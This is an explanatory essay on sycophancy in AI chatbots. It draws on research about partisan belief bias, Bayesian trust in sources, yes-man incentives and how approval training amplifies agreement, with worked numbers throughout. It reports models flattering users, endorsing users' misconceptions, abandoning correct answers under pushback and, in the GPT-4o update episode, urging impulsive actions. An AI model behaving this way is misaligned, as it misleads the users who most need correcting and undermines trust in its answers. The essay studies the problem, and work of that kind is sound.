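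The fourth experiment included 289 people who did both. When they judged truth, their average sensitivity was nearly the same for headlines that suited their politics (0.58) and those that did not (0.55). Their average threshold was −0.23 for headlines that suited their politics and +0.57 for the others. A reader with these average values would catch 52 percent of the false headlines that suited her politics and 80 percent of those that did not, and accept the rest, much like the invented reader.

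She would also reject 62 percent of the true headlines that went against her politics. Her threshold for unwelcome headlines is more than twice as far from zero as her threshold for welcome ones, so most of the gap comes from too much suspicion rather than too much trust. This fits Mercier's view that people err more often by rejecting what is true.

Knowing more or thinking harder does not seem to remove the gap. In another of Gawronski and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction to each headline, while the rest had no time limit and were told to think carefully. Careful thought made people slightly better at telling true from false, but it did not bring their thresholds measurably closer together. In the first experiment, people who rated themselves as good at recognising made-up news were better at it, but they also had a larger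 gap between their thresholds.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that good sensitivity does not rule out a large gap between thresholds. Participants who judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines had an average sensitivity of 1.21, against 0.52 for those who judged political headlines, but their gap was also larger, at 0.90 against 0.66. The two groups and sets of statements differed in other ways too. On both subjects, people who scored high on open-mindedness were better at telling true from false, but they did not have reliably smaller gaps.

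Both sensitivity and leniency help explain who believes false statements. Gawronski and colleagues found that the gap between a person's thresholds predicted belief in agreeable falsehoods much better than sensitivity did. When Hubeny and colleagues also accounted for how readily each person accepted statements in general, sensitivity mattered too, and that general readiness was the strongest predictor for political headlines.

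The largest collection of evidence is *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (2024), in which Sultan, Tump and colleagues combined the original data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. According to the German science news service idw, they found that people were more likely to call news true when it fit their politics. They also found that this effect was stronger in people with better analytical skills, who were better at telling true news from false overall.

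Evidence from outside the United States also shows partisan bias, but is less clear about the role of analytical skill. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 people in Argentina to judge politicians' claims that fact-checkers had examined. People believed claims from their own side far more readily. More reflective people showed a slightly larger bias, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

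### Belief or loyalty?

Political headlines, like the saliva test, mix what people hope is true with what they believe is true. That is a drawback for testing the argument about sycophancy, which starts from the plausibility check. A partisan may skip that check and accept a headline because she likes what it says.

*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026), by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, separates what people hope is true from what they believe. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave Americans a fake personality test and told them that it placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They actually assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece."

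In two experiments with 1,411 people, participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured the team they had joined only minutes earlier. The teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

This result suggests that part of the gap in the political studies comes from what people want to be true, so those studies probably overstate the effect of the plausibility check alone. But hope may also lead people to accept a chatbot's agreeable errors, since its users often have more at stake than a member of Team Spain.

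### Can people be equally strict?

Most of this evidence suggests that people accept agreeable errors more easily, rather than being less able to recognise them. In principle that is good news, because people could correct for a lower threshold for accepting answers without learning anything new. For example, a user could ask herself whether she would accept the chatbot's answer if it had disagreed with her.

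The benefit would be smaller than the gap suggests. With the average sensitivity in Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, a reader who moved her threshold for agreeable headlines to zero would catch 61 percent of the false ones instead of 52, but she would also reject 39 percent of the true ones instead of 30. She catches 80 percent of false disagreeable headlines, and the rest of the difference comes from her suspicion of disagreeable headlines. If she were that suspicious of every headline, she would reject most of the true ones.

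It is also unclear whether people can move their thresholds at will. Gawronski and colleagues found that asking people whether a headline was true before asking whether they would share it reduced the gap in their sharing thresholds from 0.88 to 0.48, mainly because they became stricter about headlines that suited them. But their judgments of truth still favored those headlines, with a gap of 0.80.

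Rewards for accuracy may not be enough either. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) note in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* that such rewards often reduced partisan bias in earlier experiments, which suggests that some people had been giving answers they did not believe. In their own experiments, 1,344 Americans judged political claims they were unlikely to have seen before, and rewards did little to reduce the bias.

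One possible reason is that impartiality improves accuracy only slightly. The invented reader judges 67 percent of statements correctly with her uneven thresholds, and would judge 69 percent correctly if she set both to zero. A reward for accuracy gives her little reason to change, even though she would catch many more of the errors that suit her if she did.

She may also be lenient without knowing it. If agreement makes true and false statements seem more plausible by the same amount, she will accept more of both while applying what feels like the same standard. The formulas for d' and c give the same result as when she deliberately lowers her standard. The plausibility check would work this way if statements seem truer when they match existing beliefs. Asking her to be equally strict would then do little, because she thinks she already is. She would have to be stricter with agreeable statements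 than feels natural.

None of these experiments included an instruction to hold agreeable and disagreeable statements to the same standard, so they do not show how well that instruction would work.

These studies also measured only how well people judge statements from what they already know. Pennycook and Rand excluded participants in their second study who admitted to looking up the headlines. In everyday life, looking things up is one of the main ways people learn to tell true from false. A user who readily accepts an agreeable answer has less reason to look it up, just as the students with good news had no reason to repeat their saliva test. Her lower threshold then reduces her sensitivity too, because she never finds the information that would have exposed the error.

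## Is it reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with you?

A reader may be reasonable to accept statements that match her beliefs more easily than statements that contradict them. If most of her beliefs are true, a source that keeps contradicting her is probably unreliable, and one that agrees with her is more likely to be reliable. Probability theory makes this argument precise and shows which assumption fails when the source is a sycophant.

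### What agreement is worth from an honest source

Suppose a listener thinks a claim, C, is 80 percent likely to be true. A stranger then tells her either that C is true or that it is false. She thinks he is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time.

A good source asserts C when C is true and he gets it right, or when C is false and he gets it wrong:

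P(asserts C | good) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A poor source asserts C half the time, whatever the truth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the stranger is a good source once he has asserted C:

P(good | asserts C) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.60

If he asserts C, her trust in him, meaning the probability that he is good, rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and her belief in C rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If he denies C, her trust falls to 0.34 and her belief to 0.63. In either case, she learns something about him without checking whether C is true.

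She uses her belief to judge the source and the source to support her belief, but this isn't circular, because she counts his statement only once and both changes follow from it. If she first raised her trust to 0.60 and then used that figure to work out how strongly the same statement supports C, she would count the statement twice. Her belief would then rise to 0.92, slightly more than the evidence justifies.

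Disagreement lowers the listener's trust in the stranger more than agreement raises it, and the difference grows as she becomes surer of C. If she gives C a probability of 0.99, agreement raises the probability that he is good to 0.64, while disagreement lowers it to 0.18. At 0.5 she has no opinion for him to agree with, so she learns nothing about his quality from his answer. The same calculation applies when she is confident but mistaken, and she then loses trust in the people who could correct her.

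### Do people judge sources this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people draw such conclusions. They started from a theory by Bovens and Hartmann, which resembles the example above except that in the theory a reliable source is always right. It predicts that a source gains credibility by saying something the listener already thinks probable and loses credibility by saying something she thinks improbable.

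In one experiment, 131 people read about speakers such as Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated their reliability from 0 to 10. They then read that Michael had recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough, and rated him again. Across six topics, expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered them by about 1.12, so disagreement again mattered more. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.51 points, while unexpected claims lowered them by only about 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change.

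In companion experiments, people found a claim less convincing after they learned that it came from an unreliable speaker. Bovens and Hartmann's theory does not predict this, because it treats an unreliable speaker as someone who answers at random, which gives no reason to change one's mind either way. The result better fits a rival theory by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be wrong so often that their word counts as evidence for the opposite.

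Neither theory includes a speaker who repeats whatever the listener thinks. Michael did not know what the participants believed about coughs, so they had good reason to give him credit for a sensible remark. The experiments do not show whether people withhold that credit from a speaker who knows their opinion. How users rate chatbots that agree with them is a separate question.

### When the source may be echoing the listener

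The argument for trusting agreement requires that the source's answer not depend on the listener's opinion, though it may depend on whether C is true and how good he is at finding out. A source who always agrees with her would assert C whether it was true or false, so his assertion is no evidence for C and her belief should stay at 0.80.

She usually does not know whether a source is like this. Suppose she gives a probability of one third to each of three types of source: good, poor and sycophantic. The sycophantic source always asserts C.

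| | Before he speaks | After he asserts C | After he denies C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is good | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Probability that he is poor | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Probability that he is a sycophant | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Her belief in C | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

His agreement now mainly makes her suspect that he is a sycophant. It barely changes the probability that he is a good source. That probability would be slightly higher if he disagreed, because disagreement proves that he is not just echoing her. His agreement still raises her belief in C, since he may be a good source, but by less than before.

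With these figures, agreement stops raising her trust in a source once she thinks there is about a 32 percent chance that he is a sycophant. Below that, agreement raises her trust, most of all if she never considers the possibility. In that case, agreement from a complete sycophant would raise her trust in him to 0.60 and her belief in C to 0.90, just as an honest stranger's would, when neither should have changed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) likewise found, in simulations of repeated conversation, that users who suspected sycophancy were much less likely to spiral into false beliefs.

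Chatbots do not agree with everything, so a partial sycophant is a more realistic case. Suppose the listener knows that a source echoes her half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 90 percent of the time. If the source agrees with her, her belief in C should rise to 0.87, compared with 0.97 for an equally accurate source that never echoes her. If either source disagrees, her belief should fall to 0.31, because the partial sycophant disagrees only when it is being honest. So a user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree should discount its agreement but give its objections full weight.

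Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, argue that users who expect sycophancy can recover the information behind it. For example, if a chatbot rates every business plan two points higher than it deserves, an owner who knows this can subtract two. On their account, sycophancy misleads people when they don't expect it or when it is stronger than they are used to. In their experiment, a chatbot's advice brought people with opposing leanings closer together, even though it favoured what each person already thought. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, which is consistent with experienced users correcting for sycophancy. But the correction works fully only when the answer comes in degrees and the exaggeration is predictable. If the partial sycophant above just says "yes", the listener can't tell whether he meant it.

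### When both make the same mistake

Agreement can also mislead when the source doesn't know the listener, if both have the same bias. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) describes people who never learn the truth about the questions they follow and who judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume is unbiased.

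When people judge a source by how often it agrees with them, a small shared bias can cause a large error, particularly if their own reasoning is weak. Suppose a listener's conclusions correlate with the truth at only 0.1. Even a perfectly accurate source would correlate with her conclusions at only 0.1, so she learns to treat that weak correlation as a sign of high accuracy. If a worthless source shares her bias and so correlates with her conclusions at 0.05, it will seem half as accurate as a perfect one.

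Gentzkow and colleagues show that people can come to trust unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and become overconfident in their own judgement. Reading sources from across the political spectrum does not necessarily help, because people still judge them all using the same biased reasoning. The sources in the paper's main analysis do not adapt to the reader. A chatbot that echoed a reader would match her views far more closely than an accurate source could. She might find that suspicious, but if she is unsure how good her own judgement is, she might conclude that she and the chatbot are both usually right.

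### Why employees become yes-men

If listeners reward agreement, speakers have a reason to agree. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how this can happen in a firm even when the boss wants the truth.

In the theory described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some quantity. He has a rough estimate of his own, and an employee can make a more accurate one by working harder. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the right answer, the boss can reward hard work only by paying the employee more for coming close to his own estimate. This makes sense because careful work usually comes closer to the boss's estimate than careless work does, but it becomes a problem when the employee can find out what the boss thinks.

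Suppose the employee is estimating next year's sales. His research gives an estimate of 120 units and is typically off by 10. The boss's estimate is typically off by 20. The employee has also picked up a hint that the boss expects 100, and such hints are typically off from the boss's actual opinion by 10. His best estimate of sales is about 117, since the boss's opinion deserves a little weight. But his pay depends on predicting the boss's opinion, and his best prediction of that is about 103. If the boss announces that he expects 100, the employee should say 100 and can skip the research. A user who states her opinion and then judges a chatbot's answer by how well it fits that opinion is in the same position as this boss.

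Prendergast concludes that firms face a conflict between motivating employees to work and keeping them honest. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay. He also expects that the desire to conform will make decisions more centralised.

The result depends on the boss having nothing better than his own opinion to check the answer against. If he later sees the actual sales figures, he can pay for accuracy instead. He can also keep his opinion to himself until the employee has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their views known, which Prendergast's theory doesn't explain. The blog suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

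Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that the conflict can be avoided with a contract that makes an employee both work hard and report truthfully. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, again found that paying an adviser to do research gives her a reason to misreport the results. In their theory, advisers on cheap projects understate what they find, and the employer responds by committing to ignore mild recommendations.

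### Why newspapers slant towards their readers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) reached a similar conclusion about news outlets that want a reputation for quality. In their theory, as Cheng and Reshidi explain it in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a question has two possible answers, and readers think one is more likely. A high-quality outlet always reports the truth. A low-quality outlet has imperfect evidence and wants readers to mistake it for a high-quality one.

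Suppose readers think one answer is 80 percent likely to be true, and a low-quality newspaper's evidence is right 90 percent of the time. High-quality papers are always right, so they report the expected answer 80 percent of the time. An honest low-quality paper reports it only 74 percent of the time, because most of its errors point away from that answer. Reporting the expected answer is therefore a slight sign of quality. This gives a low-quality paper a reason to suppress evidence that points the other way, even though that evidence is probably right.

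If readers never learn the truth, the paper gains from slanting until it too reports the expected answer 80 percent of the time. With these figures, it suppresses about 23 percent of the evidence that contradicts its readers. At that point readers can no longer infer anything about quality from agreement. But the slanting continues even when readers are aware of it, because if they came to believe that papers had become honest, they would again take agreement as a sign of quality, and papers would again gain from slanting.

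This incentive is weaker when readers may later learn the truth, because high-quality papers never make mistakes, so a single exposed error would show that a paper is low-quality. Suppose readers initially think a paper is equally likely to be high-quality or low-quality, and the paper wants to make them as confident as possible in its quality. It then does best to report honestly if readers learn the truth at least 30 percent of the time.

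For chatbots, this suggests that agreement should be more of a problem when users never find out whether the answer was right. A user can look up the date of a battle but may never learn whether her sister treated her unfairly. Cheng and Reshidi cite Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), who found that chatbots are more sycophantic on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. That fits the prediction, but it could have other explanations. For example, a chatbot may have less firm knowledge to set against an opinion.

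### When a good source would be bolder

An adviser who wants to look competent does not always agree with others. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that he may contradict them if he alone knows how accurate his information is.

Cheng and Reshidi show that something similar happens when an answer is a number or a matter of degree. A source that combines what the user expects with new evidence should move further from her expectation when the evidence is better:

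estimate = expectation + weight × (evidence − expectation)

A user might expect her house to sell for $300,000 while a chatbot's evidence points to $400,000. If the evidence is excellent and deserves a weight of 0.97, the chatbot should say $397,000. If it is poor and deserves a weight of 0.3, the chatbot should say $330,000. An answer close to the user's own is therefore a sign of poor evidence, which gives a company that has advertised its chatbot as highly reliable a reason to make it exaggerate. With these weights and no checking by users, the theory predicts that a chatbot with poor evidence would say about $354,000. If users check a quarter of all answers, exaggeration becomes riskier and the answer falls to about $336,000. Even if they check every answer, it stays above the honest $330,000.

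The result changes when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, as people do when they rely on the plausibility check. A check tends to expose a chatbot with poor evidence, so the company gains by keeping answers close to what users expect. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the chance of a check is zero when an answer matches the user's view and rises towards a quarter as answers become very surprising. The company's best policy is to pull about 85 percent of the chatbot's answers towards the user's view and exaggerate the rest.

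Cheng and Reshidi offer a theory, not evidence that companies behave this way. They assume that users know how the company has set up its chatbot and draw the correct conclusions from each answer, which few real users could do. In their theory, the chatbot favors agreement only if users' checking increases steeply enough as answers become more surprising, or if the advertised reliability is high enough. Within those limits, their claim is stronger than Prendergast's, because nobody in their theory rewards agreement. They therefore argue that removing rewards for agreement from a chatbot's training would leave the incentive for agreement in place.

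## How does training on human approval teach a model to agree?

In Prendergast's theory, a yes-man finds out what his boss thinks and decides to repeat it. A language model can learn to repeat a user's views without deciding to, if answers that agree with the user score well in training.

Developers start with a base model, which they have trained only to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its developers do next. They first train the model to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Approval training is the part of this process in which the scores depend on what people like.

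### From choices to scores

In the usual procedure, a rater reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

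Suppose a user says she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks if she is right. Suppose also that raters' choices fit a simple rule: an answer gets 1 point for being correct and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user. "Yes, Sydney" scores 1.5 and "No, Canberra" scores 1. With that 0.5-point lead, raters would choose the false answer in 62 percent of comparisons.

These invented raters care about the truth, but they care somewhat more about agreement. If the user had simply asked for the capital, they would have chosen Canberra over Sydney 73 percent of the time. The reward model's scores reflect both preferences.

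### From scores to behaviour

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores while staying close to the model they started with. In the ideal case, the result is:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives an answer, π is the probability after training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β sets how much the developers penalise changes to the model, so a small β means strong optimisation.

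If the starting model says "Sydney" to this user 20 percent of the time, the odds are 1 to 4. With β at 0.25, the lead of 0.5 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model says "Sydney" 65 percent of the time. This is close to the raters' 62 percent only by coincidence. With the same raters and a β of 1, the model would agree 29 percent of the time. With a β of 0.1 it would agree 97 percent of the time, so optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into near-constant agreement from the model.

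The next table extends the example to other users, assuming that the starting model ignores the user's opinion and is right 80 percent of the time.

| User's opinion | Raters choose the correct answer | Model correct before training | Model correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 73% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Right | 92% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong | 38% | 80% | 35% |

Training makes the model more accurate for everyone except users who state a wrong opinion, who most need correcting. If users who state an opinion are right 80 percent of the time, the model's overall accuracy with them rises from 80 to 87 percent. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude training had worked.

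### Errors that raters miss

Approval training could favour agreeable errors even without the example's assumption that raters like agreement. Suppose raters want only the truth and mark down every error they notice. The invented reader with uneven thresholds missed 50 percent of errors that confirmed their beliefs and 16 percent of errors that contradicted them. If a model makes 100 errors of each kind and raters miss them at those rates, they miss 66 errors, of which 50, or about three quarters, confirm their beliefs. With the average values from Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, readers would miss 48 and 20 percent, and the share of missed errors that confirm their beliefs would be 71 percent.

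If training removed exactly the errors that raters caught, a second round would leave about 25 errors that confirm the user's beliefs and 3 that contradict them. She would see far fewer errors, but about nine in ten would be ones she is inclined to accept. Real training changes general tendencies instead of deleting mistakes one by one, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

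The calculation also assumes that raters believe what users believe. This is plausible for a popular myth, which a rater may believe as firmly as the user does, but less plausible for a private mistake, such as an arithmetic error in the user's own accounts, unless the user is also the rater.

### What raters have rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in real training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to an answer being chosen, in effect using the rule from the invented example with 23 weights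 instead of two.

Their formula correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the invented example, agreement alone would raise that chance from 50 to 82 percent, so real raters' preference for agreement was much weaker. Errors in GPT-4's labels could have made the preference look somewhat weaker than it was. But a weak preference can still matter if developers optimise hard. If agreeing answers scored 0.1 higher, raters would choose them 52.5 percent of the time, which few people would notice in the data. With a β of 0.1,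 that difference in score would double the model's rate of agreement from 20 to 40 percent.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and a reward model rate agreeable falsehoods above corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each message they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

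The 95 percent figure overstates the preference for agreement. It comes from comparing detailed, persuasive sycophantic answers, the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, with corrections that give no reasons. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and the truthful answers usually won it.

Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so those who chose the false answer were not trying to have their own statements confirmed. They had no internet access, and they may have already believed the misconception or been persuaded by the answer. Either way, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score some false answers above true ones.

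Sharma and colleagues found that optimising a model against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. One method, best-of-N sampling, has a model write N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With up to 32 answers, this made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues add that the reward model did not train this sycophancy out, as one strongly opposed to it should have.

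### When optimisation strengthens agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when approval training, technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more sycophantic and when it makes it less so. They consider messages in which the user is wrong and compare the scores of all the agreeing answers the starting model might give with the scores of all the corrections it might give. If optimisation is weak, agreement increases when agreeing answers have the higher average score and decreases when corrections do.

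The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. In the example with β at 0.25, training raises agreement from 20 to 65 percent. If the starting model agreed only once in a thousand times, the same training would raise that to about seven in a thousand. Training therefore adds little agreement when the starting model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks.

As optimisation gets stronger, its effect depends less on average scores and more on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 percent, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections then score much better on average. With a β of 1, training lowers agreement from 20 to 15 percent. With a β of 0.25, which means stronger optimisation, training raises agreement to 97 percent, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are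 charming ones. So a developer who sees sycophancy fall under weak optimisation can't assume it will keep falling as optimisation gets stronger.

Counting raters' choices can also give the wrong idea of which answers score higher on average. If agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time but lose to the excellent tenth one 99 percent of the time, they win 54 percent of comparisons overall. Yet corrections have the higher average score, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns the 99 percent loss into a score gap larger than the nine smaller gaps combined.

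Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They gave a model messages that paired a question from a factual test with a user's wrong guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each message, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of messages.

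These reward models scored the correction higher than agreement on most messages. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, agreement rose with N on the messages where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest, as their theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic overall after approval training than before it.

This evidence supports the claim that models learn to agree, but in a weaker form than the argument about sycophancy suggests, because approval training can also teach a model to correct people. The net effect depends on how often agreement scores higher than correction, how large the differences in score are, and how hard the developers optimise for those scores.

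Shapira and colleagues explain why raters with opposing views may not cancel one another out. If raters prefer answers that side with whoever is asking, the reward model learns to favour left-wing answers for left-wing users and right-wing answers for right-wing users. Since it receives the user's message along with the answer, it can learn the common pattern, which is to agree with the user. This can happen even when the dataset is perfectly balanced between the two sides.

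They suggest that a rater might choose the more supportive answer either out of tact or because she shares the user's belief. If shared belief matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture. It applies directly to thumbs-up buttons, where the user is always the rater.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added that kind of signal to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

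According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and better use of memory and recent data. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

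An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose corrections score 0.5 higher than agreeing answers on the main signal, while agreeing answers score 1.0 higher than corrections on thumbs-up ratings. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the total score, corrections lead by 0.2. If they make up 40 percent, agreeing answers lead by 0.1. With β at 0.25 and a starting model that agrees 20 percent of the time, training lowers agreement to 10 percent in the first case and raises it to 27 percent in the second.

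OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

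User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first in training and then as a reason to release it. The release test measured how much people liked the answers, so it could not have caught answers that were false but pleasing. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

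The episode is weaker evidence of the cause than of the outcome. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. But the behaviour appeared after the company gave users' approval more influence, as expected if the argument is right.

### Agreement without approval training

One of the first large studies found sycophancy in base models, which suggests that approval training is not its only cause. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models with prompts in which an invented user gave a short biography and their views on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked a multiple-choice question on the same subject. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues,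 2026) summarises the result: large base models already agreed with the user's opinion, and approval training neither increased nor reduced this. Perez and colleagues thought the cause might be the text that base models learn from. People who talk to each other on sites such as Reddit often hold similar views, so a model that continues such a conversation realistically will often have the second speaker agree with the first.

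In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran the questions about AI research on OpenAI's models and got a different result. Two base models, davinci and the newer davinci-002, agreed with the user 53.7 and 53.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Some of OpenAI's later models, which had received further training, were clearly sycophantic.

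nostalgebraist had found the original result puzzling. A base model knows nothing about the character called "Assistant" in the text it is completing, so it has no obvious reason to expect that character to share the user's opinions. Readers of the post suggested that a difference in the wording of the prompt or in the way of counting agreement might explain the conflict, but the results barely changed when nostalgebraist tried both. Another reader wondered whether the models that Perez and colleagues tested had really been base models, or had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. Perez had said that they had not. The two sets of models came from different companies, so differences in the text they learned from may be responsible.

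Yao and colleagues offer a partial resolution. They tested 13 versions of five families of open models, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and later training to the released version. In the main tests, all multiple-choice, they measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer to a particular wrong one, and how far a user's claim shifted that preference. A model changes its answer only if the shift is larger than the original preference, so a claim can shift two models equally and change only the less certain one's answer. Because training after the base stage made models two to twenty times firmer in their original preferences, counting changed answers makes trained models look more independent than they are.

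A claim such as "I think the answer is B" moved every base model towards B when it came before the question. A professor's claim influenced the base models more than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. But much of the effect had little to do with anyone's opinion, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much influence as the professor's claim.

When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the team could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The released models changed their answers more than half the time on the questions where they were least certain. If the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly.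 When the same sentence came before the question, they followed it on 12 to 52 percent.

So ordinary text seems to teach these models to go along with a claim, while later training seems to teach them to back down. Going along with a claim need not be a fault. If people who write "I think the answer is B" are usually right, a model that predicts text well should treat their opinion as evidence.

Backing down fits the argument about approval better, but models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, before any approval training, already did it. In the Tülu 3 family, that version backed down most, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at each stage. Approval could still have played a part earlier, since developers may take the example answers for supervised fine-tuning from assistants that were themselves trained on approval. The experiments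 do not show whether that happened.

A model may also agree because it has learned to follow instructions, and so treats "I don't think that's right" as a request for a different answer. Yao and colleagues favour a similar explanation for several models. Once the user named an alternative, these models gave up answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. If they had been weighing the user's opinion as evidence, they should have resisted more when they were more confident.

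Role-play could also contribute, if a model has learned from its training text that assistants in such conversations are deferential. Yao and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea. When they put base models into the chat format that trained models use, which cast them as the assistant, the format neither created nor removed the behaviour. Their main experiments covered small models that answer with a single letter, so they don't show how larger models behave when they reason at length before answering.

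These causes can work together. Approval training starts from the model that earlier stages produce, and in the optimisation formula an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If a base model sometimes agrees with mistaken users, raters can then reward those answers.

### How a model picks up what the user believes

To agree with a user, a model needs some indication of what she thinks, and often she says it outright. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta factual questions and added a tentative guess, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". The wrong guess reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent. Llama 2's accuracy fell the most and GPT-4's the least. In another test, the assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user said she liked it or had written it, and less when she said she disliked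 it.

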